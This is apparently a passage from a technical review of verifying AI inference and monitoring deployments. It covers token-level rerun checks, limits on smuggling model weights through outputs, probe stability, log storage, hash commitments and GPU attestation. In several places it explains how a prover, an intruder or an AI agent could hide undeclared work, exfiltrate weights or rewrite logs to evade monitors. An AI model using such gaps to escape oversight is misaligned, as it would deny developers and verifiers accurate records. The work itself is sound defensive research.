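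Cankaya points out that batch invariance also removes evidence of how many requests the GPU was processing, because the output no longer depends on the batch size. A prover could then add undeclared requests to its batches without affecting the outputs of the declared ones. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results do change with the batch size, so that a false record of the batch size would show up in the results.

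### Accepting small differences

DiFR takes a statistical approach, which lets the two sides use different hardware. To choose a token, a model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Many serving engines then add random noise to the logits and pick the token with the highest total. A seed determines the noise, so a prover and a verifier with the same seed add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. When they do not, Karvonen and colleagues measure the gap as

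δ = (ℓ<sub>v</sub> + T g<sub>v</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>c</sub> + T g<sub>c</sub>)

where ℓ is the verifier's logit, g the noise and T the temperature, a setting for how random the output should be. The letter v marks the token that the verifier would have picked, and c the one that the prover claims. Matching tokens score zero. Suppose the verifier's choice totals 21.30 and the claimed token 21.28. Rounding could easily flip a near-tie like that, but it could hardly explain a gap of 4. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

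Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens per configuration. The honest runs varied the type and number of GPUs and the serving engine. Each dishonest run made one change: compressing the weights to 4 bits, compressing the KV cache to 8 bits, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or using the wrong seed. When the prover was honest, more than 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The method separated 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 when counting only false-alarm rates up to 1%. Detecting the 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

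Mixed hardware made small changes harder to detect. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest A100 and H200 runs differed so much that the standard score could not detect the change in temperature, though it could when prover and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software. With one other serving engine, honest runs of this model showed gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, so the team left that engine out of the main honest set. A verifier and a prover would have to agree in advance on which engines count as honest, because each one they accept makes cheating harder to catch.

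A variant of DiFR compares activations. The prover multiplies each activation by a random matrix that shrinks it to a few numbers and sends those along with the text. This detects the use of 4-bit weights after two tokens. To detect the 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with near-perfect accuracy, the prover had to send 0.375 bytes per token when both sides used H200s. When the prover used A100s and the verifier used H200s, the prover had to send 30 bytes per token, 80 times as much.

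The activations show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A prover could take text from anywhere and run it through the declared model afterwards, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks where the stakes are high. A customer cannot use either check on a closed model, because both need the model's weights. The team did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to confirm.

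### How much unexplained data an output could carry

A check that tolerates small differences accepts more than one answer to the same request, so which answer is sent can carry information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an intruder who controls a developer's inference server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary replies.

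If the checker accepts exactly one answer for a given prompt and seed, the answer can't carry a hidden message. If it accepts two, the choice between them can carry one bit, and if it accepts 1,024, the choice can carry ten bits. In general, the choice among N acceptable answers can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits, whatever method the intruder uses.

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely an honest run is to produce each token under the recorded seed, allowing for rounding noise. Their system flags answers that are too unlikely. They express the tolerance as τ bits of surprise per token and prove that, for an answer of ℓ tokens,

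chance of sending n secret bits undetected ≤ 2<sup>ℓτ − n</sup>

An answer can therefore reliably carry at most about ℓτ hidden bits. If the tolerance τ were 0.1 bits per token, an answer of ℓ = 1,000 tokens could carry up to about 100 bits, or about 12 bytes.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper's detector limited an intruder to sending out less than 0.5% of the information they otherwise could. By the paper's estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model through roughly a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, and the introduction gives it as 10<sup>−2</sup>%, or 0.01%. A million checks of honest traffic would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

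The bound also depends on the rest of the security system. The logs must be tamper-evident, the verification server must be uncompromised, and the intruder must not be able to predict which answers the developer will check. There must also be no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of messages. The check doesn't protect against a model that leaks secrets as part of its normal behaviour, since a rerun would give the same answer.

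The tolerance might also hide undeclared work from an outside verifier. Cankaya measured how detectable various changes are when a verifier reruns A100 work on an H100 without correcting for the chip. A different format for the weights produced differences 21 to 27 times as large as those between the two chips. A different batch size produced differences only 1.03 to 1.08 times as large, so an extra request in the batch would look like ordinary noise.

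### Reproducing the rounding on other hardware

If the verifier can predict every rounding step, it can demand an exact match without owning the prover's chips. Nvidia documents its tensor cores only partly, so Badash and colleagues worked out their behaviour from carefully chosen inputs. In one test they had a tensor core add 1, −1 and a tiny number. The result should be the tiny number, because 1 and −1 cancel. But if the hardware has too few digits to hold that number alongside 1, the result is zero. The team shrank the number until the result became zero, and found that Ampere chips keep values down to 2<sup>−24</sup> alongside 1. Other tests showed that the chips cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

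The team turned these findings into Hawkeye, a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It covers Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips and 16-bit and 8-bit number formats, and it matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. The paper reports that Lovelace follows the same structure as Ampere, but does not explain why the same sum comes to 0 on an L40S, a Lovelace chip, and 0.0020 on an A100, an Ampere chip. Hawkeye simulates only matrix multiplication, not attention, and the team has not yet built it into a whole model.

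Cankaya emulated a whole model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary processors. Besides the tensor cores, the emulator has to copy the order in which each kernel combines its partial sums, the points at which the software rounds to bfloat16, and the GPU's approximate functions. For exponentials alone, Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table.

The emulator matched every intermediate number that Cankaya compared in the feed-forward block on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, apart from one case on the H100. The exception comes from a family of proprietary kernels that cuBLAS sometimes chooses for texts under 250 tokens. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the emulator's outputs for one matrix multiplication were wrong, typically by one or two units in the last digit. In the attention block, the emulator matched all 71 million numbers for a 4,000-token text on the A100. Its results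 also matched when all 36 layers were run in sequence.

Cankaya reports the emulator's results for whole texts processed at once, as in prefill. Decode needs its own test because the GPU then works with much smaller matrices, with one row per request. Decode also uses different kernels from prefill, so a verifier who wants an exact match for decode can't use a single parallel pass. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token, although most frontier models have this design. It covers only Nvidia chips and only inference.

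Yang and colleagues may have filled the gap in the H100 results. They worked out how cuBLAS orders its additions and rebuilt its matrix multiplication in Triton, an open language for GPU programs. They compared the two on a GB300, using 110,813 random matrix shapes. The outputs matched byte for byte for all but 60 shapes, and those exceptions came from a bug in cuBLAS, which leaves off the end of some very long sums. They also report a complete match on the H100, apart from the same bug. Their version still needs an Nvidia GPU, however, and it covers attention only in theory.

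Matching cuBLAS's results bit for bit did not make the rebuilt version much slower than other Triton code. On large multiplications, it ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed, while Triton code that PyTorch's compiler generated without a fixed order of operations ran at 61% to 88%.

Emulation on ordinary processors is far slower, so it is practical only for a small sample. Cankaya considers a verifier who checks 3,200 requests a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This would take about three server processors at normal speed, and Cankaya multiplies by at least ten for the overhead of emulation, which gives at least 30. The overhead could be much larger, since Hawkeye takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, or about three billion operations per second. At that speed, the same daily sample would need roughly 15,000 processors.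 The real number is probably well below that, because the Hawkeye team has not optimised its code and a server processor is faster, but nobody has yet shown that 30 would be enough.

### What rounding noise does to probes

Rounding also affects developers, who may train a probe on one server configuration and run it on another. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each probe was either a linear classifier or a neural network with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each one on activations computed at batch size 4 in one number format, then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in 32-bit numbers, bfloat16 and float16. Float16 is a 16-bit format with more digits than bfloat16 but a smaller range.

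Probes that read the end of the prompt gave almost the same verdicts in every working configuration. Their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and about one verdict in 1,300 changed. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts, including those on generated text.

When the number format changed or a 16-bit format was in use, probes that read generated text were less stable. The table gives the share of verdicts that differed between two configurations.

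| Token the probe reads | All texts | Same tokens in both runs | Different tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Most of the changed verdicts occurred because the probe was judging a different answer. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the model's first token in 2.1% of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the answers had diverged. Most of this does not show up in accuracy because the verdicts change in both directions and the changes largely cancel out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing individual verdicts, and either using batch-invariant decoding or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before probing it.

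Float16 did not work on Gemma-3-4B because the model's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. As a result, 80% of the stored data contained invalid values, and Khatri had to discard this configuration.

The tests used only small models, and the tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and spotting spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they run at low false-alarm rates on harder cases. Production servers also use larger batches.

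These results are also encouraging for an outside verifier, which could check the prover's reported probe score by rerunning the same probe on the recorded text. With the tokens held fixed, the two verdicts should nearly always agree, even if the underlying numbers do not match exactly.

### What chip and library makers would have to publish or fix

To make an exact match possible, Cankaya's method requires a prover to record the GPU model, the exact weights in the format used, how the model is divided among GPUs, the versions of all software including custom kernels, the batch size at every pass, the sampling settings, and the seed. If a batch mixes prefill and decode, the prover must also record the length and phase of each request. Logging all this adds little overhead, but a verifier can use the records only if it knows how the chip and the libraries behave.

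Chip makers could publish the order in which each tensor core adds its products, how many digits it keeps, how it drops the rest, and what its approximate functions return. Nvidia's engineers presumably know what Badash and colleagues had to discover by experiment. A reference simulator for each chip model would be enough and would stay valid for the life of the chip. Makers could provide this documentation for existing hardware, whereas fixing a missing signing key would mean replacing the chip.

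Library makers would have to publish more details, and do so more often. cuBLAS can report which algorithm it would use for a given shape, but not details such as where split-K divides the sum and the precision at which it stores the partial sums. Yang and colleagues propose a short description that lists every such choice, so that two machines following the same description must produce the same bits. A library could supply one with each kernel. Driver updates need the same care because a driver sometimes compiles kernels as they load, so a new version can change the results of an unchanged program.

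Alternatively, library makers could fix the order of addition themselves. Yang and colleagues added an option to Triton's compiler that adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. Of 27 kernels they tested, 19 ran within 10% of their speed with no fixed order. They also built a tool that checks whether two compiled kernels will always give the same bits. Engineers can use it to search for a faster kernel that gives the same results.

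Serving engines need smaller changes. They would have to log the batch size and accept a seed with each request, as vLLM already does. Karvonen and colleagues ask providers to agree on one standard way of sampling tokens, which they say typically takes a few dozen lines of code.

Training takes the most work to make exactly checkable because its backward pass, which computes the gradients, often uses atomic additions, and a verifier cannot reproduce their order from any record of the settings. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, uses atomic additions in parts of its backward pass on Hopper chips, although it also has a deterministic mode. A prover that wants its training runs to be exactly checkable must turn on such modes before training starts.

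## Storage and what can be kept for later inspection

A verifier can rerun a request only if someone kept the original input, the output and the settings. Developers need records too, because they often notice a failure long after it began and need earlier data to trace it. On 25 June 2026, a cache on one of Wei and colleagues' production servers filled with corrupted data. The cache still had a valid structure and the model kept generating text, so the serving software raised no alarm. The only symptom was that AI agents completed fewer of their tasks.

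### The volume of text, activations and hashes

In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, each stored in 16 bits, one token produces 16,384 bytes (8,192 × 2) at each layer and about 1.3 MB across all layers. A service that processes 10,000 tokens per second handles 864 million tokens a day.

| Record | Per token | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-byte hash for every 1,000 tokens | 0.03 bytes | 28 MB |
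| Text, as four-byte token numbers | 4 bytes | 3.5 GB |
| The 32 active SAE features at one layer | 128 bytes | 111 GB |
| Activations, one layer | 16 KB | 14 TB |
| KV cache, all layers | 328 KB | 283 TB |
| Activations, all layers | 1.3 MB | 1.1 PB |

The SAE row allows four bytes for each feature's number and strength, and the KV-cache row assumes eight key-value heads with 128 numbers each.

Text is by far the most useful record to keep for the space it takes up. An operator who has the text and the exact model can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. A hash is useless unless somebody still has the data it was computed from.

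The service in the example is small enough to run on five GPUs, because Cankaya and colleagues assume that one GPU of Nvidia's Hopper generation produces 2,000 tokens per second. With 100,000 such GPUs, one layer's activations would come to 283 PB a day and all layers' to 23,000 PB. At their price of about €500 for a 28 TB hard drive, the drives needed to store one day of activations from all layers would cost around €400 million, while that day's text would fit on three drives.

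### Storing activations or computing them again

Interpretability researchers already store activations on a large scale, because they train SAEs on billions of them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, needed about 100 TiB (110 TB) to store activations for 8 billion tokens from one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Storing them from every point used in every layer of that model and the 2-billion-parameter model took about 17 PiB. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 PB of data for Gemma Scope 2, though that figure may include more than activations.

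Other teams avoid most of this storage. In *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, each token took 2 bytes as text and 8 KB as an activation, and the team did not save activations in advance. The model filled a temporary buffer with activations, the SAE trained on them in random order, and the model refilled the buffer whenever half had been used. As a compromise, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) recommends storing a smaller set and training on it repeatedly. This cut storage at least eightfold in every configuration tested.

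*Gemma Scope* estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than recomputing them once. That favours storage for SAE training, which may use each activation several times. A safety team, however, probably inspects only a small share of its records. If recomputing costs exactly ten times as much as storing, storing all activations is cheaper only if the team later inspects more than a tenth of them. Otherwise it is cheaper to keep the text and recompute activations only for the conversations the team inspects. The developer must then keep every model version it has served, since a newer model would produce different activations.

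### What sampling, compression and short retention save

The next table shows how much storage the example service needs if it deletes activations after 30 days. Deleting them after a week would reduce every figure by about three-quarters.

| What the operator keeps | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 16 bits per number | 425 TB | 34 PB |
| All traffic, 4 bits per number | 106 TB | 8.5 PB |
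| A random 1% of conversations, 16 bits | 4.2 TB | 340 TB |
| A random 1% of conversations, 4 bits | 1.1 TB | 85 TB |

Sampling saves the most storage but can miss rare events. If a new kind of misuse appears in 50 conversations, a 1% sample has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>) of including any of them. A developer can also keep every conversation that a monitor flags, but this does not help with misuse that the monitor fails to recognise.

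Compression keeps activations from every conversation at lower precision, and the method matters as much as the number of bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. In many models, a few positions in the activation hold much larger numbers than the rest. If the 16 values must cover the range from −800 to 800, they lie about 100 apart, and most of the small numbers become indistinguishable. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, corrects for this by subtracting each position's average and dividing by its standard deviation before compressing. The compressed data still take up about a quarter of the space of 16-bit storage.

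Yeung tested linear probes on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic. Simple 4-bit rounding reduced their accuracy by about six points. With the correction and a fixed rotation of each activation, the probes lost no measurable accuracy. An existing SAE also extracted nearly the same features from the corrected data as from the original data.

Training a new SAE on compressed data is less predictable. Only 38% of the original features reappeared after corrected 4-bit storage, and 16% after simple rounding. However, only 23% reappeared when Yeung kept the data uncompressed and changed the random seed, so much of the difference comes from SAE training itself. Yeung used two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. The probes' tasks were also easy, and a safety probe that has to work at a very low false-alarm rate might degrade more.

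*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compressed the activations of all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B for 300 million tokens. Storing each number in 8 bits and then running a general-purpose compression program reduced the data from about 20 TB to around 4 TB. The paper also gives the reduction as up to 3.6-fold, which would leave 5.6 TB. The reconstruction error was 12.5%, even with twice as many bits as Yeung's smallest format. A developer should therefore test its own probes on compressed data before deleting the originals.

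### KV caches on flash storage

Operators already store KV caches so that agents can reuse them, and the caches have outgrown the accelerators' memory. In January 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a storage system for them, now sold as CMX. It adds a layer of shared flash drives between each server's own drives and the data centre's long-term storage.

Nvidia says in its technical description that each pod, a group of several racks, will have petabytes of this flash. The storage company WEKA, in *Demystifying the BlueField-4 & Inference Context Memory Storage Announcement*, puts the maximum at 8 PB in a single chassis, enough for 28 days of the example service's KV cache. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026* (2026), Nvidia's BlueField-4 processor manages the drives directly and bypasses the host, so a monitor on the host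 would miss this traffic too.

Nvidia's product overview of June 2026 lists the benefits of storing caches as speed, lower power use, lower cost and easier sharing between machines. Nvidia does not present the caches as material for monitoring. Its technical description calls them "transient, derived, and recomputable if lost", leaves out the replication that protects long-lived records, and assigns logs and query history to the slower long-term storage. VAST Data (2026), whose storage software runs on the same hardware, comes closer to monitoring by offering "auditability" and control over how long data lasts. However, it presents these as data management for regulated businesses and does not mention searching the caches for signs of harmful behaviour.

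A developer could still train a probe on the cached keys and values. The model computes these from its activations, so the probe might detect some of the same properties as a probe trained on the activations themselves. In the example model, it would read 2,048 numbers per layer instead of 8,192. But the engine discards caches when it needs the space, so the evidence could disappear at any time.

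Sharing also makes it harder to tell whose data a cache contains. When Wei and colleagues deliberately repeated a prompt, 94% of the cache entries read for the repeat came from an earlier request. They could trace those entries because they had labelled each slot with the request that wrote it.

A more basic problem for a verifier is that Nvidia's hardware check on the stored caches doesn't protect against deliberate tampering. It uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short checksum that catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters the data on purpose can compute a new checksum to match.

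### Hash commitments and random challenges

A cryptographic hash protects against deliberate changes. Changing a single character of a record produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second record with the same hash. A prover who hands over the hash therefore commits to the record without revealing it.

In Cankaya and colleagues' design, a device at the edge of the data centre hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must send the matching records to a secure facility that does not show the text to the verifier. The facility hashes each record again to confirm that it is the original, then reruns the work.

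The prover has to keep every byte that went into the hash, including the identifiers and timestamps wrapped around each token. It also needs an index of which conversations each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 messages of one token each, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens go out one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover needs both conversations to answer a challenge to it. Putting more messages in each hash leaves fewer hashes to store but more computation to rerun when one is challenged. With one hash per month, the facility would have to repeat a month of computation.

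If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 96%, chance of finding at least one false record. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so the verifier can use the same sample size for small and large clusters. But in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, 0.1% of the output is as much as 100 GPUs produce. If the prover falsifies only 0.01% of records, the same 3,200 challenges have a 27% chance of finding a false one.

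The formula also assumes that the rerun detects every false record it checks. If it detects only half of them, the effective p is halved and the chance of detection falls from 96% to 80%. An honest prover that has lost 0.1% of its records to broken drives would fail about three of the 3,200 challenges, and the verifier could not tell these failures from concealment. The prover therefore needs backup copies, or the agreement has to allow for a few missing records.

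Operators can use the same arithmetic to look for accidental damage. Wei and colleagues calculate that checking 128 of 1,024 slots at random each round takes 37 rounds to find a single corrupted slot with 99% confidence.

### Storage for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for one year of output from 100,000 Hopper GPUs. They assume the least efficient arrangement, in which each token leaves in its own 200-byte message and each message is hashed separately. At 200 million tokens per second, the verifier would have to store 200 PB of hashes and the prover about 1,260 PB of text. The prover's drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of a data centre this size. That price does not include backup copies or the servers that hold the drives.

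Better data management would shrink these figures considerably. If each hash covered 150 messages, the verifier would need 1.3 PB. If the prover stored only a four-byte number for each token and could rebuild the packaging around it, its text would take about 25 PB.

The estimate leaves out users' prompts, which Cankaya and colleagues consider negligible next to the packaging around each output token. Prompts may not be negligible for agents. In Wu and colleagues' traces, the context averages 32,700 tokens per round, 429 of them new. If the user's software resends the whole context each round, it uploads about 131 KB of text, at four bytes per token. Even if all 429 new tokens were output, streaming them with their packaging would take only 86 KB. However, most of the upload repeats earlier rounds, so the prover could store the repeated text once and reassemble the full upload when challenged.

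### What makes a log tamper-evident

A log is tamper-evident if anyone who changes an old entry leaves a detectable trace. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>)

where r<sub>i</sub> is the new record and H is the hash function. If someone alters record 500, hash 500 changes and so does every hash after it. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes, and the chain will look intact. The latest hash therefore has to be somewhere the intruder cannot reach. A developer worried about its own AI agents could send it every minute to a machine with separate administrators. An agent could then rewrite at most the last minute unnoticed.

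A Merkle tree does the same job and makes single records easier to check. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that a record belongs to a set of a million, the prover supplies the record and 20 other hashes, which total 640 bytes. The verifier needs only the root and the number of records, so a tree built where the traffic is hashed could replace most of the 200 PB.

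Neither structure can show that entries were true when written, or that the prover logged everything. A prover could keep a valid chain of invented records. Cankaya and colleagues therefore take their hashes from the traffic itself, and both sides record when each hash arrives. A prover who instead sent one root at the end of each day would have up to a day to edit the records first.

### Retention and user privacy

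The text most useful to an investigator is also the most sensitive, because it contains whatever users typed. Storing less of it limits what a thief or a court can obtain. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased.

Deleting the text and keeping the model's internal data would not solve this. The KV cache lets the model continue a conversation, so it contains the conversation's content in usable form. That is why the reused-memory fault described earlier could leak one user's data to another. A developer can keep only the probe's scores, which reveal far less, but then it cannot check old conversations with a better probe.

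Hashes can leak text too if the text is short. When a message holds a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a verifier can hash every possible token in advance and look up the match. Unpredictable timestamps in the message would prevent this, but a standardised format might leave them out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could try 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, that is enough to guess nearly seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 messages together. But if messages are hashed together, one challenge can send several users' conversations to the facility.

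Deletion is harder to reconcile with commitments. A prover who erases a record at a user's request can no longer answer a challenge about it, and a dishonest prover could falsely claim that users requested the deletion of records it wants to hide. An agreement could reduce this problem by setting a fixed period for challenges, after which the prover may delete everything the verifier has not selected. With a 30-day period, the prover in the estimate above would hold about 104 PB at a time instead of 1,260 PB. But if a violation were discovered after two months, the verifier could no longer investigate most of the records behind it.

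## Security features in the chip: attestation, encryption and guarantee processors

A prover can invent records and still store them in a valid hash chain, so a verifier would like evidence from the machine that did the work. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have included hardware that can supply some of this evidence. Nvidia markets it mainly to customers who want to keep their data and models secret from whoever hosts the machines, which sometimes conflicts with monitoring.

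### Attestation step by step

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages to piece together how attestation works on the H100. Attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. Only a small security processor inside the GPU can read the key.

When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's digital signature on its main firmware before running it, a process called secure boot. It also takes measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and settings it has loaded.

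The GPU's protection works only with a host processor that has similar protection, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Such a processor can run an operating system and its programs in a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host's administrators never hold, and it measures the software that starts there.

A party that wants proof sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a report containing that number and its own measurements, signed with a key that traces back to the identity fused into the chip. Because the number is new each time, an old report would not match. The host processor supplies a signed report on the virtual machine.

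An attestation service then compares both reports with reference values, which are hashes of known good versions. Nvidia runs such a service itself. If everything matches, the model's owner sends the decryption keys to the virtual machine, which until then could hold only an encrypted copy of the model. This normally happens once, at startup, so it does not slow later requests.

### What a valid report proves

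A valid report proves that a genuine chip started particular firmware and that particular software started beside it, but not that the software is safe. Suppose a developer's server software includes a probe. Removing the probe changes the software's hash, but the chip will still sign a report on it. To identify the hash of the version with the probe, a verifier has to read the source code, build the program and compare its hash with the one in the report. Even if the hashes match, the probe may not work. Wei and colleagues' dead probes could have passed attestation, because the expected code had loaded.

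Startup measurements also stay the same if an attacker exploits a bug after startup. Petrie and Aarne describe a method from the company EQTY Lab that extends the record. The hardware's keys sign a temporary key together with the list of software loaded at startup. The temporary key then signs any code or data the machine loads for training. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against these signatures.

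However, the prover could run its declared work in a protected environment and its undeclared work on machines without attested software. Baker and colleagues suggest making secure boot permanent, so that every chip always runs system software that records and signs each job. The prover could then leave out a job only by tampering with the chip, which they define to include switching secure boot off. The signed records, which they call workload certificates, could confirm, for example, that a model came from particular code and data.

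This plan still has unsolved problems. The system software would have to recognise weights and data that the prover had deliberately disguised. Large training runs add another difficulty, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question. When a developer splits a model's layers among many GPUs, only some of the GPUs handle the training data, so most cannot certify what the data contained.

All of this depends on trusting Nvidia, because its signatures determine which firmware and chips count as genuine. Outsiders can check little of the system. For instance, Nvidia has attributed attestation to one security processor in a talk and to another in its patents, and Gu and colleagues could not establish the exact details. They judge that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But a government that distrusts Nvidia would have just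 as little information for settling far more important questions.

### Confidential computing and its overhead

Confidential computing runs work in an isolated, encrypted environment that the machine's operator cannot read. On Nvidia's GPUs, it encrypts the commands the host sends and the data the host and GPU exchange. Nvidia's HGX B200 and B300 servers, from the newer Blackwell generation, also encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. The GPU still has to work on unencrypted data, so confidential computing protects the data in GPU memory by blocking outside access.

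Nvidia advertises inference at up to 98% of normal speed. Its own results for a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300 show throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, so 98% is near the favourable end of that range.

Two other teams have each benchmarked one kind of machine with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with eight B200s. They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of Nvidia but presumably have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented H100 for Anonym, a Mozilla company.

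| Test | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, inference | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned inference | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned inference | 8 B200s | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, inference with standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 17.5% |

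Wang and colleagues report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode. The table divides by the normal speed, as the other two sources do. They also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token, and they advise operators to plan for 15% to 25% more capacity. They did not measure what caused the slowdown, so untuned software may account for much of it.

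Asad and Grunseid traced the overhead to its causes. One is launching work. The host sends the GPU a command for each operation or recorded group of operations, and encrypting the command channel raises the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The extra time per step is therefore roughly

number of launches × 12 microseconds

In one test that served Qwen3.5-9B to eight users at once, each decode step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. The difference matches about 185 launches. The extra time stays the same however many users share the step, so it slows large batches proportionally less. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200.

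Confidential mode also slows the movement of data between the GPU and the host. A serving engine has to copy each new token back to the host, normally while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, standard software made the GPU wait for the copy. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%. Changes to the serving software have since removed most of this loss.

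Encrypted NVLink adds its own overhead, which software cannot remove. It reduced bandwidth between GPUs by 11% to 18%, depending on how the GPUs copied the data, and increased the time for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Training is affected most because the GPUs exchange so much data.

These overheads affect where a developer should put a monitor. If a probe launched a separate operation at each of 42 layers, the encrypted commands alone would add about half a millisecond to every step. Recording the probe in the same CUDA graph as the model avoids this delay. Asad and Grunseid consider full graph recording essential for confidential serving, but a badly attached probe stops producing output under full graph recording.

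Confidential computing makes copying activations out for analysis much slower. In the 80-layer model from the storage example, a prompt of 8,192 tokens produces 10.7 GB of activations. An unencrypted link, at about 50 GB per second, would move them in 0.2 seconds. The encrypted link carries at most about 10 GB per second, so it would take more than a second, and the encryption would keep most of a processor core busy. Copying one layer's activations over the encrypted link would take about 13 milliseconds. This is a further reason to run probes on the accelerator and read only a few layers.

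### Encryption against observability

Confidential mode disables several tools that a monitor might use. Nvidia blocks the profiling of individual GPU operations and restricts precise timers, because either could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid found that one of these timers could return negative durations, and they had to put the GPU into a debugging mode to time single launches. Petrie and Aarne report that, as of 2025, confidential mode also stopped other devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. Encrypting links also prevents taps on them from reading the content of messages.

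Encryption does little harm to a developer who rents machines from a cloud company, because the developer controls the confidential virtual machine and can run probes and guard models inside it. But the cloud company can no longer read its customers' work, so a government that hoped to have cloud companies report on large training runs would lose much of the information they could provide.

The encryption also prevents the host from seeing what an intruder or an AI agent does after taking over the virtual machine, though the host can still cut the machine's power or network connection. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine fully controls the GPU's configuration, so anyone who takes it over can also undermine the GPU's protection.

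A monitor therefore has to run inside the protected environment, or its users outside that environment have to rely on signed results. In the simplest arrangement, the attested software contains the serving engine, the monitor and the program that writes the log. The verifier checks the software's hash once and then receives signed records. This would help with re-computation, where a prover might lie about the batch size to hide undeclared requests. If attested software records the batch size, the prover has to break into the environment to falsify the record.

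Baker and colleagues describe a way for a verifier to test a prover's model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Both sides read and approve the code of a test program. The prover then encrypts the model, the verifier encrypts the tests, and each releases its keys only to that program on attested hardware. The program runs the tests and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

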